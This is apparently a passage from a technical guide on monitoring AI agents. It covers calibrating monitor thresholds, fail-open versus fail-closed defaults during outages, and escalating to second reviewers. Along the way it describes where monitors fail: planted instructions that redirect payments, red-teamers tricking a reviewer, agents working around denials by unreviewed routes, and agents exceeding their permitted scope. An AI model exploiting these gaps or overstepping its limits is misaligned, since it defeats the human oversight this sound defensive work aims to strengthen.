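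Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their procedure on an image classifier that was wrong on 6.5% of cases. With a 1% error limit, it decided 79% of fresh test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% limit, it decided 96% and got 4.9% wrong. The reported bounds look too low for the sample size. At the 1% limit, about 31 of some 3,900 accepted calibration cases were wrong. For the stated 0.1% chance of failure, the formula gives a bound of at least 1.3%, not the 0.99% in the paper. An overseer who wants that much certainty should expect the classifier to decide fewer cases than these results suggest.

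The guarantee requires correct labels, and the labelled and future cases must be independent draws from the same source. Poor confidence scores reduce coverage but do not invalidate the guarantee.

An agent's actions in one session tend to go wrong for the same reason, so Gao counts whole tasks rather than treating each action as independent. To certify a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence, an overseer needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, by the same calculation as for a sample with no harmful actions. For a 10% limit, the overseer needs at least 29. Gao had only 23 such tasks in a test on browser agents, so the procedure returned no threshold at either limit.

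The effect of the limit also depends on whether it applies to actions or to tasks. If alarms are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per action means that 40% of harmless ten-action tasks trigger at least one false alarm. The running example's monitor flags only 0.48% of harmless actions, but a task of 100 harmless actions would have a 38% chance of at least one block.

### When harm is rare

A useless monitor can also satisfy a guarantee on selective risk. In the running example, the monitor decides 9,560 of 10,000 actions, for coverage of 95.6%. It wrongly clears 2 and wrongly flags 48, so its selective risk is 50 in 9,560, or about 0.5%. A monitor that clears everything has 100% coverage and is wrong only on the 20 harmful actions, so its selective risk is 0.2%.

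The monitor that clears everything scores better on both measures, even though its errors cost far more. At the costs used in the previous section, its 20 errors cost 200,000 a day, compared with about 21,000 for the 50 errors of the example's monitor. Selective risk counts a missed harmful action and a needless block as the same mistake, and needless blocks make up most of the count when harm is rare. A limit of 0.3% would therefore approve the monitor that clears everything and rule out the example's monitor, and more data would only strengthen the approval.

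Measuring harm only among the actions that run does not solve this. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, limits the rate of harmful actions among those the agent executes. In the running example, if all the undecided actions ran, 8 of the 9,940 executed actions would be harmful, or 0.08%. The system would meet a limit of 0.1% while missing 40% of harmful actions. An overseer can learn little from such a limit without comparing it with the base rate, which is 0.2% here.

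The overseer therefore needs one limit for the miss rate and another for the false-alarm rate. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) presents a method that aims to find the classifier that declines least often while keeping both rates within their limits. The method learns one region containing nearly all harmless cases and another containing nearly all harmful ones, and declines where the two overlap.

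If a monitor scores each action's probability of harm, the overseer can limit misses and false alarms with two thresholds. If the limits are 10% for misses and 0.5% for false alarms, the overseer sets the lower threshold so that no more than 10% of harmful actions score below it, and the upper one so that no more than 0.5% of harmless actions score above it. Actions that score in between stay undecided. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, a single threshold can meet both limits and no action has to be undecided.

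The example's monitor meets both limits because it clears 2 of 20 harmful actions, a miss rate of 10%, and flags 48 of 9,980 harmless ones. The monitor that clears everything has a miss rate of 100% and fails. But the 10% counts only the harmful actions that the monitor clears. If the undecided actions go to a reviewer who misses 5% of the harmful ones, the whole system's miss rate is 11.5%.

Overseers need examples of harmful actions to check the miss rate, and these are scarce. If the monitor misses two of 20, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below 28%. To certify a rate below 10%, the overseer needs at least 29 harmful actions with no misses, and finding 29 by investigating random actions would take about 14,500 investigations. In practice, overseers have to write harmful test actions themselves or collect them from past incidents. The guarantee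 then covers only harmful actions like these.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee that needs less data. Suppose the overseer has *n* harmful actions with known scores, and a threshold below which the monitor clears an action. If the monitor would clear *k* of them, the threshold is acceptable when

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

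The extra 1 counts the next harmful action as a miss. With 99 harmful actions and a limit of 10%, the overseer can raise the threshold until the monitor clears nine of them.

The proof relies on symmetry. If the next harmful action comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor clears the action only if its score is among the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 10%.

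This is an average over all the samples that the overseer might have drawn. For 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%, the binomial bound would allow only four misses in 99, not nine. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a medical image model could miss, and repeated the test with 1,000 random splits of the data. The model missed 9.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded the limit. An overseer who calibrates one monitor once has only one split, so the binomial bound is more useful if a high miss rate would be serious.

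The method also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Miss rates meet this condition, because lowering the threshold for clearing actions can only reduce misses. Selective risk does not meet it, since raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 in the ten-case table increased the risk from 14% to 33%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when this condition fails, the basic method can exceed its limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to procedures whose result hardly changes when the data change by one case.

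Averages can hide rare harms here too. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which text from a web page or email changes one field of an agent's action, such as the account that receives a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields. A 1% limit on violations across all fields would therefore allow violations in about 8% of these fields if all the violations occurred there. In one test with a 10% overall limit, violations averaged 2.9%, yet the system let through every attacked field of this kind.

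Rahman and colleagues instead gave each kind of field its own threshold and limit. With a 2% limit on fields that determine where an action goes, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models. But the system also stopped much legitimate work. On recorded runs, agents completed 10% of tasks when it rejected every flagged action, compared with 35% without a defence. Restoring flagged fields to trusted values raised this to 25%.

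Each separate limit also needs its own calibration data. With *n* calibration examples, the lowest limit the method can certify is 1/(*n* + 1), because the formula counts one miss even when there are none. The researchers had at most 22 password and credential fields to calibrate on, so the lowest limit they could have certified for those fields was about 4%. They had to pool these fields with other high-risk ones, and the resulting guarantee does not cover credentials on their own.

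### When the inputs change

All these guarantees assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. A new model behind the agent, a new tool or a different team of users can break that assumption, and the limit may then fail without any visible sign.

Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and used the resulting thresholds on another, for tasks such as extracting names and answering questions. The error rate exceeded its limit in 14 of 16 transfers. These were hard tests because the models' error rates on the new data were above the limit to begin with.

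Gao found the same problem in a test closer to agent monitoring, in which the probe had to predict whether an agent would carry out instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One version ranked harmful attempts above harmless ones 92% of the time, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. For two other versions, thresholds set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20% on the test cases. Gao calculates that if the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time.

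If the overseer can measure how much the inputs have changed, part of the guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This works when only the mix of cases has changed and the same input would still get the same label. For other changes, Rahman and colleagues show that the violation rate is at most the old limit plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. A distance of 0.05 would raise a 2% limit to 7%. Overseers will rarely know this distance for a new kind of work.

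Another approach adjusts the threshold after each outcome. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses such a method to control long-run risk without assumptions about where the cases come from. In Kotte's experiments, a related method cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but it failed on the same 14 transfers as the fixed thresholds. The method also requires feedback on whether each accepted answer was right. For a monitor, that would mean investigating the actions it clears, and many harmful ones could run before the threshold had adjusted enough.

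*SHIFT-JEV* uses separate thresholds for known conditions and switches to the stricter of two certified thresholds when an input is unfamiliar or a drift alarm is triggered. The paper acknowledges that no certified guarantee is possible for changes nobody has seen. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) states more generally that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assumptions about how the old and new conditions are related or a system that sometimes declines to act.

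A stricter threshold helps only if the monitor's more confident verdicts are still more likely to be right. In Rabanser and Papernot's image tests, the gap to the ideal curve widened as the changes became more severe, and the classifiers made more confident errors. After a change, an overseer should therefore investigate a random sample of confident verdicts as well as the undecided ones.

Recalibrating on labelled cases from the new conditions restores the guarantee, but coverage may fall. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who no longer left the exact text of their target in view. With a fixed threshold from a simpler defence, violations occurred in 4.8% of the fields that determine where an action goes, above the limit of 2%, and in 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating their own method reduced the rate to 0.04%. But the scores had become almost uninformative, so meeting the limit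 meant blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields.

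## When the monitor returns no verdict at all

The thresholds and guarantees discussed so far all need some output from the monitor, even if it is only a middling score. During an outage the monitor returns nothing, but the software around it must still either stop the agent's action, which is called failing closed, or let it run, which is called failing open. The software does this automatically, so if the overseer has not chosen a default, the system will use whichever one the error handling's programmer chose.

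By 1975, computer-security researchers had a general answer called "fail-safe defaults", the principle that a system should refuse access unless it has a positive reason to grant it. One argument for this is that it makes mistakes in the system easier to notice. Every large system has cases nobody thought about and code that does not work as intended. When the default is to refuse, a mistake locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a system that permits by default lets in someone who should not have access, and nobody may notice in ordinary use.

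According to Anthropic, an expired login token in earlier versions of Claude Code made every request to the monitor fail. Claude Code then denied every action that needed a check until it had a new token, which users could hardly have missed. The software in *Unread or Unenforced* had the opposite default. It counted failed readings as "safe", so nothing stopped working when a reading failed.

The main argument for failing open is that work continues. An agent that runs unattended overnight and stops at the first missing verdict can sit idle for eight hours because of a five-minute outage at midnight. Some tasks are also dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a database from one server to another. Repairing the outage may require actions that the monitor has to approve. And users who keep losing work to faults in the monitor may switch it off for good.

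### What an outage costs

When the monitor is down for everyone, a missing verdict carries no information about the action. No action gets a verdict, whether harmful or harmless, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk stays at the base rate. In the running example, the base rate is 0.2%, compared with a risk of 1.4% for the example's usual undecided actions.

At the costs used earlier ($10,000 for a harmful action and $20 for a needless block), running an unreviewed action and blocking it both cost about $20. The two costs match only because of the numbers invented for the example, but the comparison shows that an outage is a weaker reason to block than an "unsure" verdict. Sending the action to the reviewer who misses 5% would cost only about $6.40, but an outage would create many more reviews. The example's agents take about 417 actions an hour, so one hour without the monitor would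 produce nearly as many reviews as a normal day's 440.

The tie disappears if the action can wait. Blocking costs $20 when the user loses the action altogether, but if the monitor is back in ten minutes, the action is merely late. Suppose delay costs $2 an hour. The longest wait worth accepting is then the expected cost of running the action unreviewed, divided by $2 an hour.

| Action | Loss if harmful | Expected cost of running it unreviewed | Longest wait worth accepting |
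|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | $100 | $0.20 | 6 minutes |
| The example's typical action | $10,000 | $20 | 10 hours |
| Deleting the only copy of a customer database | $10 million | $20,000 | over a year |

The overseer should decide whether to keep holding an action based on how much longer the wait will be. If the second action has already waited nine hours and the monitor will probably return within another hour, the overseer should keep holding it, because the nine hours are lost either way.

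The 0.2% applies only when a failure affects all actions alike. If one action gets no verdict while the monitor handles others normally, something about that session may have caused the failure, and it may be related to harm. For example, a safety filter that refuses the monitor's request has reacted to something in the conversation. The overseer needs a separate risk estimate for failures like these.

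### Claude Code's rules

When Claude Code's monitor is down, the agent can still do most reading and most file edits in the working directory, because these run without a check. The outage mainly blocks shell commands and network operations. The table gives the rules that Anthropic had documented by November 2026. A subagent is a second agent that the main agent gives part of a task to.

| What went wrong | What happens | What the agent learns | Retry? |
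|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor's model is unavailable | The action does not run | The model is temporarily unavailable, often with the cause, such as a timeout | Yes, after a few seconds |
| The monitor's reply is unreadable | The action does not run | Auto mode could not evaluate the action | Yes, and the next attempt usually works |
| A separate safety filter refuses the monitor's request | The action does not run | This is not a judgment that the action is unsafe; continue with other tasks | No |
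| The conversation is too long for the monitor | If Claude Code cannot shorten it, the user gets a permission prompt; in an unattended run, the action does not run | Nobody reviewed the action and it did not run | Only once the conversation is shorter |
| Anthropic's server returns no verdict | The action does not run | The cause, if known, and whether a retry can help | Once, if the cause allows it |
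| The monitor cannot review a subagent's final report | The main agent receives the report anyway | A note to verify the work, or a security warning if a filter refused the review | No retry documented |

Whether to retry depends on how likely the cause is to go away. An overloaded server may have room in a few seconds. If a filter blocked the request because of something earlier in the conversation, a retry will fail the same way because it sends the same text. An error saying the model is "unavailable" can also persist. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service also returns that message when the customer's account has no permission to use the monitor's model, and every retry will fail until someone grants access.

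Claude Code used to treat a filter's refusal as an ordinary block. The agent received the same rejection message, and the refusal counted towards the limit on repeated blocks. Both were misleading because the monitor had never judged the action.

An overlong conversation is the only case in the table where Claude Code asks the user about the action. Without the prompt, an interactive session would be stuck. Claude Code first tries to shorten the conversation by compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. Compaction can restore the monitor's verdicts but make them worse. The monitor rereads the conversation at each check to find limits the user has set, such as "don't push", and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the message that set one. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any limit that must hold. Such a rule takes effect before the monitor sees the action, so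 it also holds during an outage.

Only the last row of the table fails open. There are reasons to treat a report differently from an action, because the monitor has already had a chance to check each of the subagent's actions, discarding the report could waste hours of work, and whatever the main agent does next also goes through the monitor. But the report may contain false claims or instructions that an attacker planted, and the note protects against these only if the main agent heeds the note.

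The same refusal by a safety filter produces a neutral message when it concerns an action and a security warning when it concerns a report. This difference is reasonable because a blocked action can do no harm, so its message only needs to be accurate, while the warning is the only protection for a report that nothing blocks.

Claude Code also distinguishes a review that failed from a review that the server does not offer. In many sessions, the server checks actions as part of its normal replies. If a reply arrives complete but without review results, or if the server indicates that it does not review the session, Claude Code sends its own requests to a monitor instead. If the reply breaks off before the results arrive, Claude Code denies the action. An organisation's own gateway can accidentally cause the first outcome by dropping the review results, or the second by cutting replies short,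 so an auditor should test the whole connection, including the gateway.

### The stop after ten missing verdicts

When the server reviews the agent's actions, Claude Code ends the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. It used to immediately deny each action that received no verdict and let the agent continue indefinitely. It now also pauses before some denials to delay the agent's next attempt.

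The form of the stop depends on the session. A user at the keyboard sees a warning, and sending another message restarts the count. An unattended run ends and reports an error that the program that started it can detect. A subagent stops early, and the main agent receives its output so far with a note about why it stopped. Some denials do not count towards the ten, including those where a user's script changed the command after the review.

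Ten is a generous limit. Even if half of all responses lacked a verdict by chance, ten in a row would happen only about once in a thousand sequences. A turn that reaches the limit has almost certainly met a lasting fault, and further attempts would only waste computing time. However, an agent facing such a fault may make nine futile attempts before anyone learns of it. The stop limits wasted effort but adds no protection against harm, because none of the unreviewed actions ran.

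### What Codex tells the agent

OpenAI's Codex confines its agent to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. The reviewer judges only requests to go beyond the sandbox, so a reviewer outage doesn't affect work inside it. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, a complete outage would have held up only the 720 that needed a review.

When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and, according to OpenAI, tells it not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise must stop and ask the user. Codex reports a timeout separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

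The distinction between a timeout and a denial matters because a language model acts on what it reads. An agent that mistakes a timeout for a denial might abandon a good plan, or spend an hour on a "safer" version of a harmless command. But a timeout does not prove the action safe either, and an agent told only that the action wasn't denied might try to get the same result by a route that needs no review. A better message would state that the action did not run and that nobody has judged it. It would also give the number of retries allowed and forbid other routes to the same result in the meantime.

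### Cloudflare's broken bot detector

Cloudflare's network stands between many websites and their visitors. One of its products, Bot Management, scores every request to estimate whether a person or a program sent it, and website owners can write rules that block requests scored as automated. On 18 November 2025, Bot Management failed across the whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which lengthened the list of traits, or features, that the detector's model uses. The software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new list exceeded 200, and the module crashed.

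At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The new proxy returned an error page for all traffic that depended on the bot module, so it failed closed. The old proxy kept handling requests without errors but gave each one a bot score of zero. As a result, sites with rules against bots blocked many legitimate visitors, while sites that did not use the score were unaffected.

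The old proxy had in effect turned a missing verdict into a bot verdict. Cloudflare's scores run from 1 to 99, with low scores indicating bots, and a zero means that the detector computed no score. A rule that blocked all traffic scoring below a threshold therefore also blocked traffic with no score. If missing scores had defaulted to a value that indicated a human, every bot would have passed, and it might have taken much longer for anyone to notice. Reserving a number for missing scores was not enough, so software that handles a monitor's output should check that a verdict exists before it compares a score with a threshold.

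The fault was also hard to recognise. Cloudflare regenerated the list every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced the bad version, so the network kept recovering and failing. The engineers suspected an attack. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

Other products had different defaults during the same outage. Access, which checks logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed. People who could not log in saw an error page, but those already logged in could carry on. The email filter lost one source of data about senders and kept running with lower accuracy. Both defaults seem right, since admitting everyone to an internal application would be far worse than a morning without it, and a slightly weaker spam filter is better than no email. Less sensibly, the login page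 for Cloudflare's own control panel depended on a service that was down, so many customers could not log in to change their settings.

Cloudflare's December recovery plan, *Code Orange* (2025), identifies two places where better error handling would probably have kept customers from being affected. The module that read the bad list should have fallen back on checked default values. When the module crashed, the proxy should have let traffic through with a passable classification instead of dropping it.

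Cloudflare reported the work complete in May 2026. A system now first uses its last working configuration, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service for that product. Bot Management fails open. Cloudflare also now releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise.

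Failing open makes sense for a bot detector because one unwanted visit usually harms a website much less than being offline does, but this reasoning does not apply to an agent that is about to delete a database. "Fail stale" is more useful to an overseer if it means keeping the previous version of the monitor's model and instructions ready to run in case an update is faulty. Reusing an old verdict is a poor safeguard, because the files, the user's wishes or the command itself may have changed since.

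### A default with a deadline

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide what to do when a sensor fails. In a US reactor, several separate channels measure the same quantity, and the protection system shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when enough of them signal danger. In one example from NRC (2004), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission document, three switches measure oil pressure in the turbine, and the reactor trips if two of them detect low pressure.

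When a channel fails, the operators can bypass it, so that the system ignores it, or trip it, so that the system counts it as signalling danger. According to B&WOG, a group of reactor owners, a system that normally needs two signals out of four will need two of the remaining three if the operators bypass the failed channel, but only one if they trip it.

Suppose, for illustration, that each working channel has a 1% chance of giving a false signal over some period and a 1% chance of failing to signal in a real emergency, and that the channels fail independently.

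| Fourth channel | Signals needed | Chance of a needless shutdown | Chance of missing an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 2 of 4 | 0.06% | 0.0004% |
| Bypassed | 2 of the other 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Tripped | 1 of the other 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |

Bypassing the channel makes a missed emergency about 75 times as likely as before, and tripping it makes a needless shutdown about 50 times as likely. Needless shutdowns carry risks too, so tripping the channel immediately is not obviously safer.

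Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, operators have 72 hours to place most kinds of failed channel in the tripped state, though a plant may be allowed to calculate its own limit from the risk. The limit is six hours for one kind of sensor on the coolant pumps. If operators miss the deadline for a main power sensor, they have six more hours to shut the reactor down. They may bypass a failed channel for up to 12 hours while they test the others.

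People have disagreed about how long the deadline should be. An earlier proposal would have extended it from one hour to six. The NRC noted that this would increase the frequency of core melts after a failed shutdown and reduce the frequency of those after a needless one. A later risk analysis, which the TSTF (an industry task force on these rules) cites, examined a deadline of 72 hours, plus the six hours for shutting down. B&WOG wanted no deadline at all for the fourth channel in its members' reactors, and pointed out that several plants already had permission to bypass that channel indefinitely.

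An overseer with several monitors that vote on each action could use nearly the same rule, ignoring a failed monitor for a set time and then counting it as a vote to block. The 72 hours are a poor guide for an overseer with only one monitor, because the reactor still has three working channels during that time. A closer parallel is the rule for the two channels that monitor a reactor at very low power. If both fail, the operators must immediately open the trip breakers, which drops the control rods into the core.

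When the reactor's deadline expires, the system becomes more cautious. An overseer who lets some agent actions run unreviewed during an outage can set a similar deadline, perhaps an hour, after which those actions also have to wait. A deadline after which held actions run automatically would make the system less cautious, and anyone able to keep the monitor down long enough could get those actions through without review.

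### Setting the defaults

The overseer should first sort the agent's actions by how easily someone could undo them, since that largely determines how much damage a harmful action would do. Four classes are probably enough to begin with.

| Class of action | Default without a verdict | If the monitor stays down |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, and edits with a saved earlier version | Run, and log for later review | Hold after a set time |
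| Changes that take effort to undo, such as new settings on a test server | Hold and retry | Ask a person, or run in a reversible form |
| Payments, outside messages, software releases, deletions without a backup | Hold and retry | Ask a person, or end the task |
| Urgent repairs, such as revoking a leaked password | Alert a person at once | Follow a rule set in advance for that action |

Anthropic's list of what its monitor blocks by default is a good source for the third class. It includes forcibly overwriting a repository's history, mass-deleting data in cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. Reading belongs in the first class only if sending is in the third. An agent that reads a password file during an outage does little damage as long as it cannot send the contents anywhere.

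Ordinary code has to do this sorting, because the monitor has returned no verdict. Code can recognise a payment or a forced overwrite by its form, but it cannot predict what an unfamiliar script will do. Anything it does not recognise should therefore go into the third class, in line with the fail-safe default.

Retries need a limit, which a rough calculation can set. Suppose that 90% of missing verdicts come from temporary faults, where each retry has an 80% chance of working, and 10% come from lasting faults, where no retry works. The first retry then succeeds 72% of the time. If all earlier retries have failed, the second succeeds 51% of the time, the third 21% and the fourth only 5%, because each failure makes a lasting fault more likely. With these numbers, two or three retries are worthwhile. If the error message already identifies a lasting cause, such as a filter's refusal, the system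 should not retry.

Each retry should come after a longer pause than the last, so that thousands of agents do not all call a recovering monitor at once. During Cloudflare's outage, retries and a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the control panel for another 50 minutes after the detector was working again. The software can safely repeat a request for a verdict, but repeating the agent's action might send a payment twice. Similarly, Claude Code does not resend an interrupted request to the agent's own model once a tool call is complete, because the call might then run twice.

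The log should record missing verdicts separately from denials, with the cause, the number of retries and what finally happened to the action. In the running example, the monitor flags about 60 actions a day. If the 417 actions held during an hour's outage were added to that count, the day's total would be about eight times the usual figure, and the agents would appear to have become dangerous. Separate records also let operators set an alarm on the share of actions without a verdict and estimate the risk for each cause. Users should be able to see the difference too. Claude Code marks such an action as "Not run" and adds that the check had no usable answer. But if the action was stopped because of an unreadable reply or a filter's refusal, it does not appear in the list of recently blocked actions, so someone who checks only that list will miss it.

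Finally, the overseer should test the system with the monitor switched off, preferably on a copy, using planted actions from each class, such as deleting a worthless file. The test should also cover a monitor that returns nothing, one that returns a verdict late, one that returns nonsense, and one that gives every action the same score, as Cloudflare's old proxy did. It should include a monitor that fails only every few minutes, because that pattern misled Cloudflare's engineers. For each failure, the overseer checks whether the right actions ran, what message the agent received, whether the agent then tried another route, and whether anyone got an alert.

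The test should continue until the monitor is back. The system should then send held actions to the monitor gradually for a fresh review, because a deletion that was harmless when it was requested may have since become harmful. The people who would repair the monitor also need to practise doing so without its approval. Cloudflare found that its own security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed. It has since built backup access to 18 key services, and more than 200 of its staff took part in a drill in April 2026.

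## Passing undecided cases to a second reviewer

An overseer can escalate an undecided action to a second reviewer, which can be a slower or stronger model, the user, or a member of staff. In the running example, escalating is better than blocking only if this reviewer misses fewer than about 10.5% of harmful actions. The evidence that a second review always improves on the first is weaker than it seems, and so is the evidence that a person is the best second reviewer.

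### How a second look can lose true catches

Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor with the fast filter alone and with the slower second stage added, which rechecks what the filter flags. The tests used the 10,000 real tool calls and 52 overeager actions mentioned earlier, plus 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The overeager actions were ones that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards.

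| Test set | Measure | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the filter flagged, so false alarms can only fall and misses can only rise. If the first stage misses a share *m*₁ of harmful actions and the second clears a share *m*₂ of the harmful ones it receives, the two together miss

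*m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂

On the overeager actions, *m*₂ works out to about 11%. The second stage also cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received, so it separates overeager actions from harmless ones fairly well. But about three in five of the pipeline's misses were actions that the filter had flagged. The test set has only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

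The second stage receives the same facts as the first, and only the final instruction differs. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudged consent. The slower stage may let more through because a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to find an excuse, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

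Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on the base rate of harmful actions and the costs of errors. In the running example, the filter alone would cost about $30,000 a day, mostly from about 850 needless blocks, while both stages together would cost about $35,000, mostly from missed harm. The two-stage system would be cheaper if harmful actions were half as common. It may be cheaper even at the example's base rate, since a needless block in Claude Code often leads to only one retry.

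An overseer could also treat disagreement between the stages as an undecided case. In the example, this would add about 810 undecided actions a day, roughly two of them harmful. At that 0.26% risk, escalating to the reviewer who misses 5% costs least. The total cost would fall to about $19,000 a day, but someone would have to review the 810 cases.

### When a stronger model helps

In Codex, the sandbox acts as the first stage and the reviewer agent as the second. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the coding agent found a safer way to continue after four of the reviewer's seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

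The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeagerness. It denied 99.3% of planted instructions to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the added cases through because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its judgment. They also warn that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, misled the reviewer into approving commands.

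An outside test found much higher miss rates on vague instructions. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks that deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The answer key allowed only the user's own. Across the tasks, Claude Code's monitor approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Codex's approved 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35.

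The researchers then sent the same requests to a stronger model from each company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests that reached Claude Code's second stage, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict.

A stronger reviewer could not have known the answer in most of these cases. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. False alarms also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code.

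The added rules came from the answer key and were complete, but a busy user's reply may not be. Still, the results support asking the user about vague instructions and using the stronger model only for cases that can be decided from the record. Asking early is even better, since none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs when they received the rules at the start.

### A chain of reviewers with a guarantee

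An overseer can arrange several models from cheapest to most expensive and have each one pass the cases it cannot decide to the next. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) gives a way to set the confidence thresholds so that the whole chain keeps its error rate below a chosen limit. Its models judge which of two texts people would prefer. Each model answers if its confidence is above its own threshold and otherwise passes the case on. If the last model's confidence is also too low, the case stays undecided.

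The method sets the thresholds on labelled cases, starting with the strictest, much as an overseer would for a single monitor. To keep coverage high, Jung and colleagues also needed a better measure of confidence. They show the model five examples of one annotator's labels to simulate that annotator, repeat this for five annotators, and average the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between stated confidence and agreement with people.

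In a test on summaries, the target was 90% agreement with the majority of human annotators, with a 10% chance allowed that a given calibration would fall short. The chain met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It decided 55.7% of cases, more than half of them with the two cheaper models. GPT-4 alone, with a 90% threshold on its stated confidence, decided 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of the splits. An overseer who wants the guarantee should therefore expect many cases to remain undecided even after the last model.

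The guarantee also covers only agreement with the people who labelled the data. If those people overlook harmful actions, a chain that reliably agrees with them will miss those actions too.

Later work applies deferral to single steps of an agent's task. In *ReDAct* by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), a small model chooses an agent's next step in simulated household tasks, and a large model chooses instead when the small one is unsure. Deferring about 15% of the steps was enough to match the large model's success rate. With one pair of models, deferral raised success from 68% to 81%, compared with 78% for the large model alone. But deferring randomly chosen steps at a similar rate gave 77%, and each figure is uncertain by a few points. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the large model for some of the steps, and only a little came from choosing which steps to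 defer.

The researchers also found that uncertainty in the choice of action predicted mistakes better than uncertainty in the reasoning before it. This suggests measuring the uncertainty in a monitor's verdict itself.

### How well people catch dangerous commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. The 86.4% miss rate in the running example comes from this study. The testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked for permission to act. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Claude Code's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

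A person's value as a second reviewer depends on how much their catches overlap with the monitor's. The monitor blocked 800 commands that testers approved. Testers blocked 6 of the 116 commands that the monitor allowed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Adding a person behind the monitor would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who clicked fastest may have reached 50 prompts soonest. But the decline fits approval fatigue, where people stop reading prompts because nearly all of them are harmless.

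Careful reviewers might do better than 13.6%, since the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about the prompts. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands they refused. Anthropic had an interest in the result too, since it published the study in the announcement that made its monitor the default.

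Other researchers have found higher catch rates when people knew that reviewing was their job. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the actions that broke instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task.

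A second group in Yan's study had help from a model that allowed eight harmless actions and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People still approved those seven 46% of the time. Some of these approvals may have reflected real preferences. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would consider harmful. But more than a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

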